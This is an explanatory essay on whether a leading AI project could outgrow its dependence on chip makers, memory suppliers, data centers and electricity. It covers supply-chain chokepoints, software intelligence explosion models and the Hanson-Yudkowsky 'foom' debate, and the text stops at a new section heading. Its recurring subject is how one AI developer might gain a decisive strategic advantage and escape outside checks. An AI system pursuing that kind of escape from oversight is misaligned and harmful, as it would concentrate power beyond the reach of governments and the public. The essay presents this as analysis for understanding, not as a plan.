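# Whether a leading AI project can outgrow its dependence on outside chips, energy and supply chains

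## What a leading AI project needs from the outside world

AI companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google write software that runs on very large numbers of specialised chips. Other companies manufacture the chips, supply the memory and generate most of the electricity. For years this was an ordinary division of labour that mainly interested investors, but it raises questions about who holds power once AI systems can do the research that improves AI.

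Suppose a developer's AI systems can propose changes to training methods, write the code, run the experiments and interpret the results with little help from people, and that the developer owns or rents a fleet of chips to run them on. What must it still obtain from others, and how soon would it be affected if they refused? The answer bears on whether a leading AI project could get far ahead of everyone else. A leading AI project here means the developer, with or without a state behind it, that has the most capable systems at a given time.

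The usual term for the extreme case, a "decisive strategic advantage", comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). An actor has one if it holds "technological and other advantages sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), an essay from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, considers a route that doesn't rely on military force. The leader might outgrow the world, producing more than everyone else combined and then continuing to pull away.

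Economies that grow at the same steady percentage keep their relative sizes forever. Forethought instead considers a world where machines do both mental and physical work. Output then buys more machine labour, which makes more output, and larger economies grow faster than smaller ones. In its toy equation, output at time t is Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t), where Y₀ is starting output and k is a constant. If two economies start at 60 and 40, the smaller reaches only 60 by the time the larger has doubled to 120, and 80 when the larger reaches 240.

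Smaller economies that trade with one another count as one, so the growth equation favours a leader only if it produces more than half of world output. Forethought thinks a country might reach that share, and considers it plausible but unlikely that a single company would. The essay acknowledges that most economists do not expect AI to accelerate growth significantly. The equation also treats output as a single good, whereas real growth requires many different goods, and no country makes all of them; chips are the standard example.

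### The path of one AI chip

Nvidia, an American company, designs the chips that provide most of the world's AI computing power and pays other companies to make them. AMD, Google and Amazon do the same with their own chips. All four rely on specialised design software, sold mainly by two American companies, Cadence and Synopsys. Chip design therefore depends on a few suppliers, nearly all in the United States.

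Chip manufacturing starts with extremely pure silicon. A handful of firms grow it into crystals and slice the crystals into wafers, the thin discs that will carry the circuits. These firms are Shin-Etsu and SUMCO in Japan, GlobalWafers in Taiwan, Siltronic in Germany and SK Siltron in South Korea. Chip factories also use purified gases, which come from a wider range of industrial companies, including Linde and Air Liquide. They also need photoresists, the light-sensitive coatings that take the circuit pattern, which are made mostly in Japan. Closelooknet's *Who Owns the AI Chip Buildout?* (2026), an anonymous analysis, puts Japan's share above 90%, but that figure is a rough guide at best.

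A lithography machine then projects the pattern onto the coated wafer. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only one company in the world, ASML of the Netherlands, supplies the machines that use it. Each takes 18 months to build, according to MacroPolo, a research site on China's economy. EUV lithography is the clearest example of a chokepoint, a step with so few suppliers that a refusal to sell stops every later step. The consultancy Deloitte expected etching tools and design software to become chokepoints too by 2026.

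The Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) does most of the fabrication, the printing of the processor itself. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware, estimates that TSMC has about 90% of the world's capacity in the advanced processes that AI chips use. This is the figure that matters to a leading AI project, because older processes yield markedly weaker chips. Other estimates of TSMC's share are lower because they count more kinds of business. TrendForce's *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026) gives TSMC 72.5% of the revenue from making chips to other firms' designs, using old and new processes, compared with 5.9% for Samsung of South Korea and 5.4% for SMIC of China. For the following quarter, Lahiri (2026), in *What Is Going On with Taiwan Semiconductor Stock on Friday?*, reports a figure of 75% from Counterpoint Research. The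 market research firm IDC, which also counts companies that make chips of their own design, expects only 44% for 2026, according to Zeng (2026). Most of TSMC's advanced capacity is in Taiwan, though it already makes Nvidia's Blackwell chips in Arizona.

A processor is of little use unless data reaches it fast enough. High-bandwidth memory (HBM), made of vertically stacked memory chips, supplies that data, and three companies make it. Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026) puts SK Hynix's share of the HBM market at 50% in the second quarter of 2026, Samsung's at 33% and the American firm Micron's at 18%. A year earlier SK Hynix had 64% and Samsung 15%, so buyers can switch between the three to some extent. China's CXMT may become a fourth supplier, and analysts quoted in Herald Business' *Micron closes in on SK hynix in DRAM market share* (2026) are watching how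 far it will expand into HBM.

Packaging joins processor and memory. TSMC's method, known as CoWoS, sets them side by side on a thin layer of silicon wiring, since conventional packaging cannot fit enough connections between them. Other firms, including ASE of Taiwan and Amkor of the United States, take some of the overflow, but TSMC is again the main supplier for leading AI chips. Epoch's benchmarks put its capacity at 13,000–16,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 and 65,000–75,000 at the end of 2025, roughly a fivefold rise, and Zeng reports a target of 125,000. An established supplier can evidently expand this much in a couple of years, but that is little guide to how long a newcomer would need.

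As a result, the bottleneck in chip production has moved. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) places it in packaging in late 2024 and early 2025, then in memory during 2025, and suggests the memory shortage will probably last through 2027. Processor wafers were less of a constraint because Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon used only about 11% of the leading-edge supply in 2024 and 2025 and could outbid phone and laptop makers for more. They couldn't do the same for memory because they were already taking nearly all of the supply by the second half of 2025. Epoch expects wafer supply to tighten too, once newer AI chips move to the manufacturing processes that phone chips use.

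Buyers have more choice of supplier after the packaging stage. Many companies build servers, including Foxconn and Quanta in Taiwan and Dell and Supermicro in the United States, and a buyer can switch between them relatively easily. Ownership of data centers is more concentrated. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that five American hyperscalers, the companies with the largest fleets of data centers, owned over 70% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. Google is both a hyperscaler and an AI developer, with about a quarter of the world total. OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost all the computing power they use, so they depend more directly on data center owners than on TSMC.

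Finally, a leading AI project needs electricity. Thousands of companies around the world sell it, but a given site usually depends on one grid connection or on its own gas turbines, which come from a few makers such as GE Vernova, Siemens Energy and Mitsubishi Heavy Industries.

### Stock and flow

These inputs differ in what happens when their supply stops. Compute is the computing power of AI chips that are installed, powered and usable. The common unit is the H100-equivalent (H100e), the peak 8-bit performance of one Nvidia H100. It lets analysts add up different kinds of chips, but a peak rating can overstate how well a chip performs in practice. A project's stock of compute is the chips it can already use, and the flow is the new chips that reach it each year.

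Suppose a project has 1 million H100e and expects another million over the coming year. If deliveries stop, it ends the year with 1 million instead of 2 million, but its research can continue on the machines it has. If the electricity fails and there is no backup, its usable compute drops to zero immediately.

The further up the supply chain a stoppage occurs, the longer the project can go without noticing, because chips already past the blocked step still get finished. Epoch estimates that factories print the processor about 16 weeks before a finished chip ships and package it about 8 weeks before.

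| What stops | Suppliers | Chips already running | New chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| EUV machines | One: ASML | Unaffected | Existing factories keep printing, but cannot add EUV capacity |
| Processor fabrication | One dominant: TSMC | Unaffected | Deliveries last about 16 weeks more |
| High-bandwidth memory | Three: SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | Unaffected | Deliveries last at least 8 weeks more |
| Packaging | One dominant: TSMC | Unaffected | Deliveries last about 8 weeks more |
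| Rented data centers | A few, mostly American | Lost to the tenant at once | Lost to the tenant at once |
| Electricity | Many sellers, but often one connection per site | Stop at once | Cannot run on arrival |

A project that stopped receiving new chips would still fall behind quickly, because the supply has been growing so fast. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia shipped almost three times as many H100-equivalents in 2025 as in 2024. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) estimates from Nvidia's revenue that the industry needs roughly 12 months to produce as many AI chips as already exist. At that pace, a project that would otherwise have grown with the industry would have half as many chips as expected after one year without deliveries, and a quarter as many after two.

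Buyers who expect a supplier to cut them off can stockpile. Samsung shipped an estimated 7 million stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to Chinese customers in December 2024 alone, before new American export controls all but closed that market. This looks like stockpiling, though the shipments do not show how many working AI chips were made with the memory.

Better software can also make up for missing chips. Algorithmic efficiency is how much capability a given amount of compute yields, and it doubles when the same result needs half the compute. Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by that efficiency. If the project without deliveries doubles its efficiency during the year, its 1 million H100e do what 2 million would have done before. With the deliveries, it would have had the equivalent of 4 million. Its effective compute has therefore doubled despite the refusal, but is half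 what it could have been. Which matters more depends largely on what its rivals did that year.

### From need to influence

Arguments about dependence often conflate four questions: whether an AI project needs an input, whether the project can replace that input, how long replacement would take, and whether the supplier can turn the need into influence. TSMC makes nearly all the advanced chips, but that alone doesn't mean that TSMC, Taiwan or Washington can tell an AI project what to do.

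What a leading AI project needs from outside depends on its goals. To continue its current research, it needs electricity, a building and the right to use its chips. It needs TSMC and SK Hynix only if it wants more chips, and ASML only if someone wants to build more chip factories.

A project can replace a supplier by switching to another seller or by making the product itself. Switching is simple for servers but hard for memory while all three memory makers are effectively sold out. To illustrate the second option, Forethought asks readers to imagine the United States having to rediscover everything ASML has learned before it could produce more chips. This is a reason to expect the task to be very difficult, but it doesn't show that it's impossible, especially for a project with an enormous number of AI systems doing research.

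How much a delay in getting new chips matters depends on how far the project is ahead of its rivals. Davidson and colleagues estimate that training a new top model takes about three months, whereas building a new chip factory takes years. Two years without new chips could ruin a project whose rivals are six months behind, but do little harm to one that is far ahead and still improving its software.

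A supplier's leverage over an AI project is hard to establish. Leverage here means the ability to change what a project does by withholding, or threatening to withhold, something it needs. The supplier must be able to cut off that project in particular. ASML's machines contribute to OpenAI's research through TSMC, Nvidia and a cloud company such as Microsoft, so ASML could not cut off OpenAI by refusing to supply TSMC without also hurting Apple and most of the electronics industry. A cloud company can refuse a single customer, but that customer may find another provider. Scarcity by itself may bring a supplier only better terms. Epoch notes reports that major customers have offered to pay for SK Hynix's new production lines, and even for the EUV machines to go in them. This is a strong bargaining position, but nothing in those reports suggests that SK Hynix has used it to decide what anyone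 does with AI.

A supplier that refuses to sell also loses revenue, and the side that can better withstand the break has the upper hand. Forethought builds on this with an example in which one country makes more than half of world output and a sudden end to trade cuts everyone's production to a third of its former level. The country still makes more than half, so it can credibly threaten to stop trading and can demand favourable terms for continuing. This argument depends on everyone losing the same proportion of output. If a country with 60% of world output fell to a tenth of its former production while the others fell to a third, its share would drop to about 31%. A single company that has just automated its research is in an even weaker position because it starts with far less than half of world output.

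Who ends up with power depends on which inputs further AI progress requires. Davidson and colleagues expect power to concentrate among the owners of AI chips and algorithms if software improvements are enough, and to spread to Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands if progress also needs better chips. Opinions on whether a leading project can outgrow its suppliers fall roughly into three groups. Some people think automated research could improve software so much and so quickly on existing chips that a project would leave its rivals behind before any supplier's refusal took effect. Others think progress will keep requiring new chips, more electricity and physical experiments, which leaves every project dependent on companies and governments that can say no. Still others expect a leading project to sell its AI's services and spend the proceeds on factories, machines and energy until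 it has its own industrial base.

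## The view that better software frees a project from its suppliers

On this view, a leading AI project can use the chips it already has to run AI systems that do AI research. When these systems find a better algorithm, the same chips can run more of them, or more capable ones, which then look for the next improvement without any new deliveries from suppliers. If each round of improvement comes faster than the one before, the result is a software intelligence explosion, in which AI progress accelerates because AI systems are improving AI software, with no additional hardware. Software here means everything except the hardware, including training data, training methods and the tools that surround a trained model.

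Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, start by assuming AI that can do every task in AI research. Training a system takes far more compute than running one copy of it, so a developer that finishes training can use the same chips to run many copies. They estimated in early 2025 that the chips needed to train a leading model could run hundreds of thousands of copies, and they expected many millions within a few years. The first AI researchers may be inefficient. If an AI has to think for thousands of seconds to match one second of an expert's thought, ten million copies do the work of a few thousand people. But better software also reduces the computation each task needs. Eth and Davidson estimate that software efficiency doubles about every six months before automation, and guess that automation would shorten this to a month or two.

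The supply of chips grows much more slowly. Epoch AI estimates that the world's AI computing power doubles about every seven months, while Davidson and colleagues inferred a slower doubling time of 12 months from Nvidia's revenue. At Epoch's pace, a project that receives no new chips for a year would end the year with about 30% of the compute it would have had if it had grown with the industry. If its software efficiency doubles every two months, it would make up that loss in about three and a half months. A supplier's refusal would therefore do little to set the project back against a rival that hasn't automated its research, but a rival that has would get both the software gains and the new chips. Many proposed government rules track chips or apply above a certain amount of training compute, and Eth and Davidson expect rapid software progress to make such measures outdated for the leading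 developers.

### When the loop speeds up

Ideas get harder to find, so adding AI researchers doesn't guarantee faster progress. Eth and Davidson illustrate this with a toy model in which one AI researcher writes one paper a month and two papers double efficiency. After two months, the same chips can run two researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers, they need three months. If the one after that takes 18, four researchers need four and a half months, so progress slows. If instead the requirement grows by only half each time, from two papers to three, the two researchers finish in a month and a half, and each later doubling takes less time than the last. Eight months after the start, this version of the model reaches infinite progress, which suggests that it leaves something out.

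The returns to software research, written r, are the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Each doubling of efficiency therefore takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the one before. But the same chips can by then run twice as many AI researchers, so each doubling takes 2^(1/r) / 2 times as long as the one before. Doublings speed up if r is above 1 and slow down if it is below 1.

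If the first doubling of software efficiency takes three months, ten doublings (a gain of about 1,000 times) take about 19 months at r = 1.2 and 74 months at r = 0.8. These figures assume that twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. In practice, they would duplicate some of each other's work and compete for the same chips to run experiments. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), by Davidson and Thomas Houlden, includes a penalty for this, p, which changes the factor to 2^(p(1/r − 1)). Their median value, p = 0.3, means that doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by only about 23%.

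| r | Ten doublings with no penalty (p = 1) | Ten doublings with p = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 74 months | 38 months |
| 1.0 | 30 months | 30 months |
| 1.2 | 19 months | 26 months |

The penalty slows an explosion but also softens a fade-out, because a lower p at the same r implies that the difficulty of finding new ideas rises more gradually. The gap between the two cases shrinks from more than four years to about one.

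A project could also get far ahead with r below 1. In an example from Eth and Davidson, r is 0.7 and the first doubling takes one month. Each later doubling takes longer than the one before, but software still improves about 30-fold in a little under a year. The initial jump in research speed can therefore matter as much as whether progress accelerates afterwards, at least for a project that only needs to get through a year without deliveries.

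### Where the estimates of r come from

No developer has fully automated its research, so estimates of r have to come from human researchers. They essentially compare the growth of software efficiency with the growth of research effort. Eth and Davidson rely most on image recognition, where Epoch AI found that training efficiency doubled about every nine months between 2012 and 2022. Using the number of researchers as a stand-in for effort, Epoch estimated r at 1.4, with a range of 0.8 to 2.4. Its central estimates for other fields were 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.6 for the data efficiency of reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and 3.5 for programs that solve certain logic problems. Language models are closer to what an AI project would be improving. For these, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) cites an estimate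 of 1.89 by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, with a range of 1.07 to 3.21.

These numbers come from research done while compute was growing quickly. Forethought starts from the image recognition figure and adjusts it for a project with automated researchers and a fixed set of chips.

| Step | Estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Image recognition research | 1.4 |
| More efficient training also produces more capable models | 2.8 |
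| Further gains come from work after the initial training | 4 |
| Compute for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| Researchers no longer get larger machines on which to find new algorithms | 1.7 |
| Returns get worse by about 2030 | 1.2 |

Most of these steps are judgements, and small changes to them matter. In the first adjustment, Davidson and Houlden double r as a compromise between small machine learning experiments, which suggest multiplying it by 1.7, and studies of human productivity, which suggest 2.5. If they had used 1.7 and kept the other steps the same, their final estimate would have been about 1.0, which is the boundary. They allow for this uncertainty by giving a wide range, from 0.4 to 3.6.

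### How much progress could fit into a year

Forethought's forecast combines r with three other uncertain quantities: the penalty for parallel work, the initial jump in research speed, and how far software can improve before it reaches a limit. The scenario begins when 30 AI systems, each as capable as a human researcher and 30 times as fast, replace every researcher at an AI company. Davidson and Houlden expect software progress to become 2 to 32 times as fast, with a median of 8. They repeatedly draw random values for all four quantities and count how often each outcome occurs.

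Davidson and Houlden conclude that software alone has about a 60% chance of compressing more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20% chance of compressing more than ten. A "year of progress" includes the recent gains from both extra compute and better software. Since they credit each with half, three years of progress means six years of software progress at the earlier pace, which is equivalent to increasing effective compute about 1,000-fold.

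Six years of progress would be a millionfold increase. Forethought, drawing on an estimate by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, suggests that this could turn 30,000 expert-level AI researchers into 30 million much more capable ones, each thinking four times as fast. If a project achieved anything like that on its existing chips, it would have little need for the next delivery from TSMC.

The forecast assumes that nobody pauses to understand the new systems, check their safety or consider the legal risks. It also assumes that more AI labour can largely make up for scarce compute in experiments, which is disputed. Davidson and Houlden put little faith in the exact percentages. Their estimate of the chance that progress will accelerate, also about 60%, follows almost directly from the range they chose for r, since 58% of the values they draw from it lie above 1. The figure therefore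 summarises their judgement rather than providing independent evidence for it.

*AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario about the arrival of superhuman AI, describes a faster explosion. Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, who wrote its research supplement, rely less on r and more on estimates of how long human researchers would take to develop superhuman AI without AI assistance, and then consider how much AI would speed up the work. They estimate that AI matching the best human programmers would make software progress 5 times as fast, and that AI also matching the best researchers would make it 417 times as fast. Forethought puts the chance of an explosion faster than *AI 2027*'s median scenario at roughly 20%.

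Most of the acceleration in *AI 2027* comes from the step between an excellent programmer and an excellent researcher, and AI companies have far less data to teach good research judgement than to teach programming. They also buy data from outside suppliers. Firms such as Scale AI supply demonstrations by human experts, and Mechanize builds training exercises from real software.

In a separate essay on data, Forethought argues that a shortage would slow a software explosion without stopping it. Better software can reach the same result with less data, but once AI surpasses human experts, it has to create better examples from scratch. It also has to learn its own new techniques without the millions of human-written explanations that taught it the old ones. Forethought replies that even if every step takes 50% longer, later steps can still come faster than earlier ones. This assumes that the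 percentage stays the same. If good training data gets harder to create as AI moves further beyond human knowledge, the delays will grow and could cancel out the acceleration.

### More AI researchers or more kinds of research

Using a single value of r means assuming that more AI researchers can substitute for better ones. Tadepalli finds this implausible because it would mean that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli therefore separates efficiency, the amount of research AI can do per unit of compute on tasks it has already learned, from capability, the share of research tasks it can do at all.

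If AI can do half of the research tasks, people still have to do the other half, however much AI labour is available. Tadepalli gives the maximum amount of research as L / (1 − α)^(1/(1 − σ)), where L is the work the human staff could do alone and α is the share of tasks AI can do. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how readily one research task can replace another. When it is below 1, a shortage of work on either group of tasks limits output. With Tadepalli's value of 0.61, a company that has automated half the tasks can never do more than about six times the research its staff could do alone. At 90% the limit is about 370 times. Automating more tasks without improving efficiency helps only for a short time, because the same AI labour has to cover more tasks.

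The condition that r exceed 1 therefore becomes two conditions. A doubling of cumulative research must more than double both the AI labour the chips can supply and the limit that the remaining human tasks impose. If either condition fails, progress eventually slows.

Tadepalli estimates the returns to efficiency mainly from how quickly AI's compute needs have fallen for a given score on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions. Combining this with three estimates based on training, Tadepalli finds that efficiency grew by 0.92 a year on a logarithmic scale. Research staff at leading developers grew by 0.86 on the same scale, so the returns are 0.92 / 0.86, or 1.07. For capability, Tadepalli uses tests by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, in which the length of task AI can complete has doubled every 131 days since 2023. Each doubling would automate about 60% of the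 remaining human work. After subtracting the part of this trend due to additional compute, Tadepalli puts the returns to capability at 3.45.

Efficiency is therefore the more likely obstacle. In simulations that allow for errors in the data, efficiency meets its condition in 56% of runs and capability meets its condition in 85%, but both do so in only 49%. Tadepalli warns against reading the 49% as the probability of an explosion, and the data support that warning. One of the four efficiency estimates is about a tenth as large as the others, and without it the returns to efficiency would be about 1.26. If compute for experiments counts as part of the research effort, as Tadepalli's widest range allows, the returns drop to 0.8.

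Tadepalli's model also has people doing some of the research at every stage, whereas Eth and Davidson start from a company that has automated all of it. The capability condition no longer applies once all research is automated. Tadepalli's model treats superhuman research judgement as an ordinary gain in efficiency, so it can't represent an explosion like the one *AI 2027* describes.

### How strong the loop is today

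Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, test whether AI already improves AI research enough to keep progress accelerating without more people or compute. They multiply three effects: how much research improves algorithms, how much better algorithms improve AI, and how much better AI improves research. Progress keeps accelerating on its own if the product is greater than 1. They measure AI's abilities on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. Given their estimates for the other two effects, a one-point rise in that score would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive to reach that threshold.

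They estimate the actual productivity gain at about 9% for each point of model improvement. Anthropic's Claude models improved by 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.8. Studies from the start of that period did not clearly show that AI made engineers more productive. By 2026, Anthropic's staff reported that Claude made them four times as productive, which works out at about 9% per point, compounded. To reach 15% per point, productivity would have had to rise about ninefold.

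The fourfold gain is self-reported, and Cunningham and colleagues think it is very likely an overestimate. Technical workers in a METR survey reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, and even a twofold gain would amount to only about 4% per point. The 15% threshold is also uncertain. It assumes that algorithms become three times as efficient each year, but the paper also cites an estimate of ten times, which would lower the threshold to about 7%, below Anthropic's reported gain. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop is probably not strong enough yet but is getting stronger, and they don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

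Anthropic has also tried to measure how much of its research is done by AI. For an index released in September 2026, it sorted its work on developing models into 378 kinds of task. As Tadepalli describes, it weighted each by the staff time spent on it and rated how far AI had automated it. Anthropic said that Claude "led" 26% of this work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. These figures are self-reported too. Anthropic used its own models for the ratings and published only the totals, so outsiders can't check individual ratings. Even if Claude could do that 26% alone, by Tadepalli's formula the company could do at most a little over twice the research its staff could do without AI. The rapid rise is better evidence for the software view than the current level.

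Other company figures also show heavy use of AI but do not measure how much faster research has become. According to Cunningham and colleagues, Anthropic reported that the lines of code each engineer added per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute devoted to AI coding grew 100-fold in six months. Anthropic's comparison of research decisions comes closer to measuring the speedup because it bears directly on research judgement, though it too comes from the company that sells the model. Its Mythos Preview model beat human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, compared with 50% for the models it released in 2025.

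### What software alone cannot provide

Supporters of the software view accept that improvements on fixed chips have a limit. Forethought assumes that this limit is 6 to 16 tenfold improvements beyond the first fully automated AI research, and that r falls to zero along the way. Its essay on data adds that some algorithms help only with more training compute, which could halve r and very plausibly prevent an explosion.

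A software explosion would also take place inside data centers. Cunningham and colleagues think AI might improve rapidly at narrow, easily checked tasks such as optimizing code while progressing much more slowly elsewhere in the economy. Forethought is more optimistic and expects highly capable AI to learn most other jobs from a few months of data. Even if Forethought is right, an AI that knows how to run a chip factory would still need the factory itself.

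A project that rents its data centers could also lose access halfway through the explosion, before its advantage became decisive. If it got to the end, it would have a very large number of excellent researchers and engineers but would still need other people's factories, machines and materials to build what they designed.

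## The view that a project stays tied to suppliers and governments

People who doubt that a leading AI project could break away from the rest of the world usually make two claims. The first is that the project will keep needing chips, machines, knowledge and customers that only a much larger economy can provide. The second is that this need lets suppliers and governments influence what the project does. The two claims need different evidence, because depending on a supplier doesn't always give that supplier influence. A hospital cannot run without electricity, for example, but the electricity company has no say in how the doctors treat patients.

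The classic argument for lasting dependence comes from a debate that began in 2008 between Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist at what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects their blog posts. "Foom" is their word for a sudden rise in one AI's abilities as it improves itself. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* gives Yudkowsky's definition, in which the rise takes weeks or hours and leaves that AI far smarter than anything else around. Hanson thought it possible that the world economy would start growing 100 to 1,000 times as fast at some point in the next century, but he didn't think this would happen inside a single project.

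### Hanson's case for shared growth

Hanson imagines a company called UberTool, whose tools help improve one another. It keeps its main improvements to itself until its costs are so low that it can enter and dominate most industries. The closest real example he knows is the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart, whose team developed the mouse and an early hypertext system in the 1960s. Engelbart deliberately used computer tools to build better ones, and he foresaw what future tools would look like long before most people did. Yet his team never became radically more productive, even at improving its own tools. It lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Hanson's explanation is that a useful tool takes thousands of small insights, most of which come from a large community of builders and users.

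The argument therefore depends on how AI improves. Hanson separates a system's architecture, its most important and least modular features, from its content, the many smaller parts that developers can add or exchange. If AI gets better mainly by accumulating content, developers who share standards and trade improvements will outpace anyone who works alone. A lone project could pull far ahead only by making a long series of powerful architectural discoveries that everyone else missed. Twenty discoveries that each doubled a system's effectiveness would make it about a million times as effective, and Hanson thinks even this would not be nearly enough. In a passage that Muehlhauser reproduces, Hanson adds that high-level architecture made only a modest difference in 60 years of AI research. AI Impacts, a research group that summarised his views, reports that he could change his mind if shown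 examples of single innovations that greatly improved a system's performance.

Hanson's other main premise is that trade makes a small group more productive. In *Dreams of Autarky*, Hanson (1999) argues that people who think about the future expect too much autarky, or self-sufficiency. Isolated groups become more capable over time, but groups that trade do too, and they stay far ahead. For one group to take over the world, its progress would have to depend only on advances in its own field, and that field alone would have to be enough for a takeover. Hanson knew of no technology that met both conditions.

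He illustrates the problem with machines that could assemble products atom by atom. When he was writing, manufacturing made up about 15% of GDP, and its machinery and other physical capital made up only about 5%. The new machines would directly make only that 5% cheaper. Making the rest of manufacturing cheap would also require automating everything else that happens in a factory, including quality control, waste management and recovery from errors. An AI project with brilliant software would face a similar limit if software were only a small part of what its plans required.

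Hanson notes that when firms buy inputs from one another, the winner's suppliers share in its gains. If an AI project doubles its revenue and spends the money on chips, Nvidia and TSMC earn more, and they can use the profits to expand production for the project's rivals too.

In *Foom Debate, Again*, Hanson looks for historical support in the three events that he thinks greatly and lastingly accelerated growth: the arrival of humans, farming and industry. The gains spread more equally each time, and he attributes all three events mainly to better ways of sharing innovations. He considers this a useful but weak guide to what AI will do. Three events allow only two comparisons, and a company that keeps its discoveries secret could avoid the sharing that he thinks made the later gains more equal.

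### Yudkowsky's reply

Yudkowsky agreed that suppliers hold a project back. Engelbart had to buy processors from a company like Intel and electricity from a power company, and his discoveries couldn't improve either. Improvements compound only through the work a project does itself, so a project is more likely to pull ahead of others if it brings more work in-house.

Yudkowsky's example is a factory that can build copies of itself. At first it might make 25% of its own parts, then 50%, 90% and 99%, and still need one expensive computer chip from outside. If many countries advance through these stages together, none of them suddenly gains a military advantage. But once a factory can make all its own parts, its owner no longer has to wait for anyone else to build a new plant before using a discovery. He thought a lead of days, or even minutes, could then become decisive if very fast artificial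 researchers were working on the next improvement.

Yudkowsky thinks a project can outgrow its dependence on others, while Hanson thinks efficient producers normally remain dependent. Hanson agreed that factories would gradually automate but replied that production need not become local, since each group could automate a different step and ship its products to the others. Yudkowsky countered that computers in 2008 mostly did their own calculations and seldom sent hard problems to distant specialised processors. That comparison now supports Hanson's view, because OpenAI and Anthropic run most of their work on specialised chips in other companies' data centres.

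Yudkowsky and Hanson also disagreed about whether AI developers would have much to exchange. Yudkowsky pointed out that AI programs had such different designs that one could rarely use what another had learned, so improvements would stay with the project that made them. Hanson replied that new technologies usually start in many incompatible forms and later settle on common standards, and that commercial developers care more about compatibility than academics do.

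Later developments partly support both Hanson and Yudkowsky. Hanson emphasized common designs and accumulated content, and most leading language models use variants of the transformer architecture and learn from enormous amounts of human writing. But Yudkowsky doubted that the world would end up with many narrow AIs, each good at one job, and today's leading models do many different jobs. Companies can also trade without sharing their discoveries. Anthropic and OpenAI sell the use of their best models while keeping the models themselves, and many of their training methods, secret. Trade therefore spreads growth only if knowledge leaks out anyway or if suppliers and customers keep a large part of the gains.

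Yudkowsky sees a problem for everyone else even if AI developers do share everything, because AI systems could install one another's improvements but people could not install them in their own brains. He compares humanity to a country that nobody can invest in and that cannot adopt new technology. Hanson answered that AIs would still rely on property rights and other institutions to keep the peace among themselves, so they would have reason not to threaten those institutions by attacking people. His answer addresses people's safety much more than their share of the new wealth.

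### Automating the whole economy

Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett use economic statistics to reach a conclusion close to Hanson's. In Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, they argue that AI could make the economy grow ten or more times as fast as today, but mainly by doing ordinary work. They expect research and development to contribute much less.

Labour productivity in the United States grew by about 1.9% a year between 1988 and 2022. Erdil and Barnett estimate that private and public research together contributed about 0.4 percentage points, or roughly a fifth. About half came from giving workers more equipment and buildings, and much of the rest from better management, learning on the job and the spread of existing knowledge. Employers spend about 20 times as much on labour overall as on research labour. A 1% increase in labour raises output by about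 0.6%, which Erdil and Barnett think is around five times the effect of a 1% increase in research. Critics could object that these figures understate research, but Erdil and Barnett calculate that its effect would be only half that of labour even if it were responsible for all the productivity growth that extra labour and equipment do not explain.

They also expect AI to take over many ordinary jobs before it can replace researchers. They judged that only six of the 14 tasks in a medical scientist's job require abstract reasoning alone, including just one of the five most important. The others involve work such as handling toxic materials and preparing tissue samples. This argument is good for laboratory science but weaker for AI research, most of which happens on computers. If Anthropic's estimate of how much of its research Claude already leads is even roughly right, AI research could be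 one of the first complex jobs that AI takes over.

Their remaining premise is that software research needs experiments as well as ideas, so a project with a fixed set of chips would eventually run short of compute. They knew of no good estimate of how soon this would happen. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* likewise lists shortages of chips or energy among the most credible reasons for AI growth to depart from its current trend, along with the automation of AI research.

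Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, who left Epoch to found Mechanize, have taken the view further. In the interview *AGI is Still 30 Years Away*, they reject the idea of an intelligence explosion but expect explosive economic growth, with the economy doubling every year or two. They don't expect AI that can do what people do until 2045 or later. Someone who expects it much sooner could still accept their main point that such fast growth would involve the whole economy.

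If they are right, a leading AI project would need the rest of the economy both as its market and as the place where most of the work gets done. But AI could be widely used without being widely owned. Suppose that wages make up 60% of output and that AI comes to do half of the work they pay for. If one developer supplied all the AI and charged a third of the old wages, it would collect 10% of output. That is far below the share of more than half that a project would need to outgrow the world under Forethought's growth equation, but far more than any company earns today. The statistics on research don't show how such revenue would be divided between AI developers, chip makers and everyone else.

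Research could also matter more to a contest between projects than to total growth. If every country can buy AI to do its office work, all of them get richer and none gains much on the others. A discovery that only one project knows about may add less to world output than automated office work does and still put that project ahead.

### Why compute is easier to control than ideas

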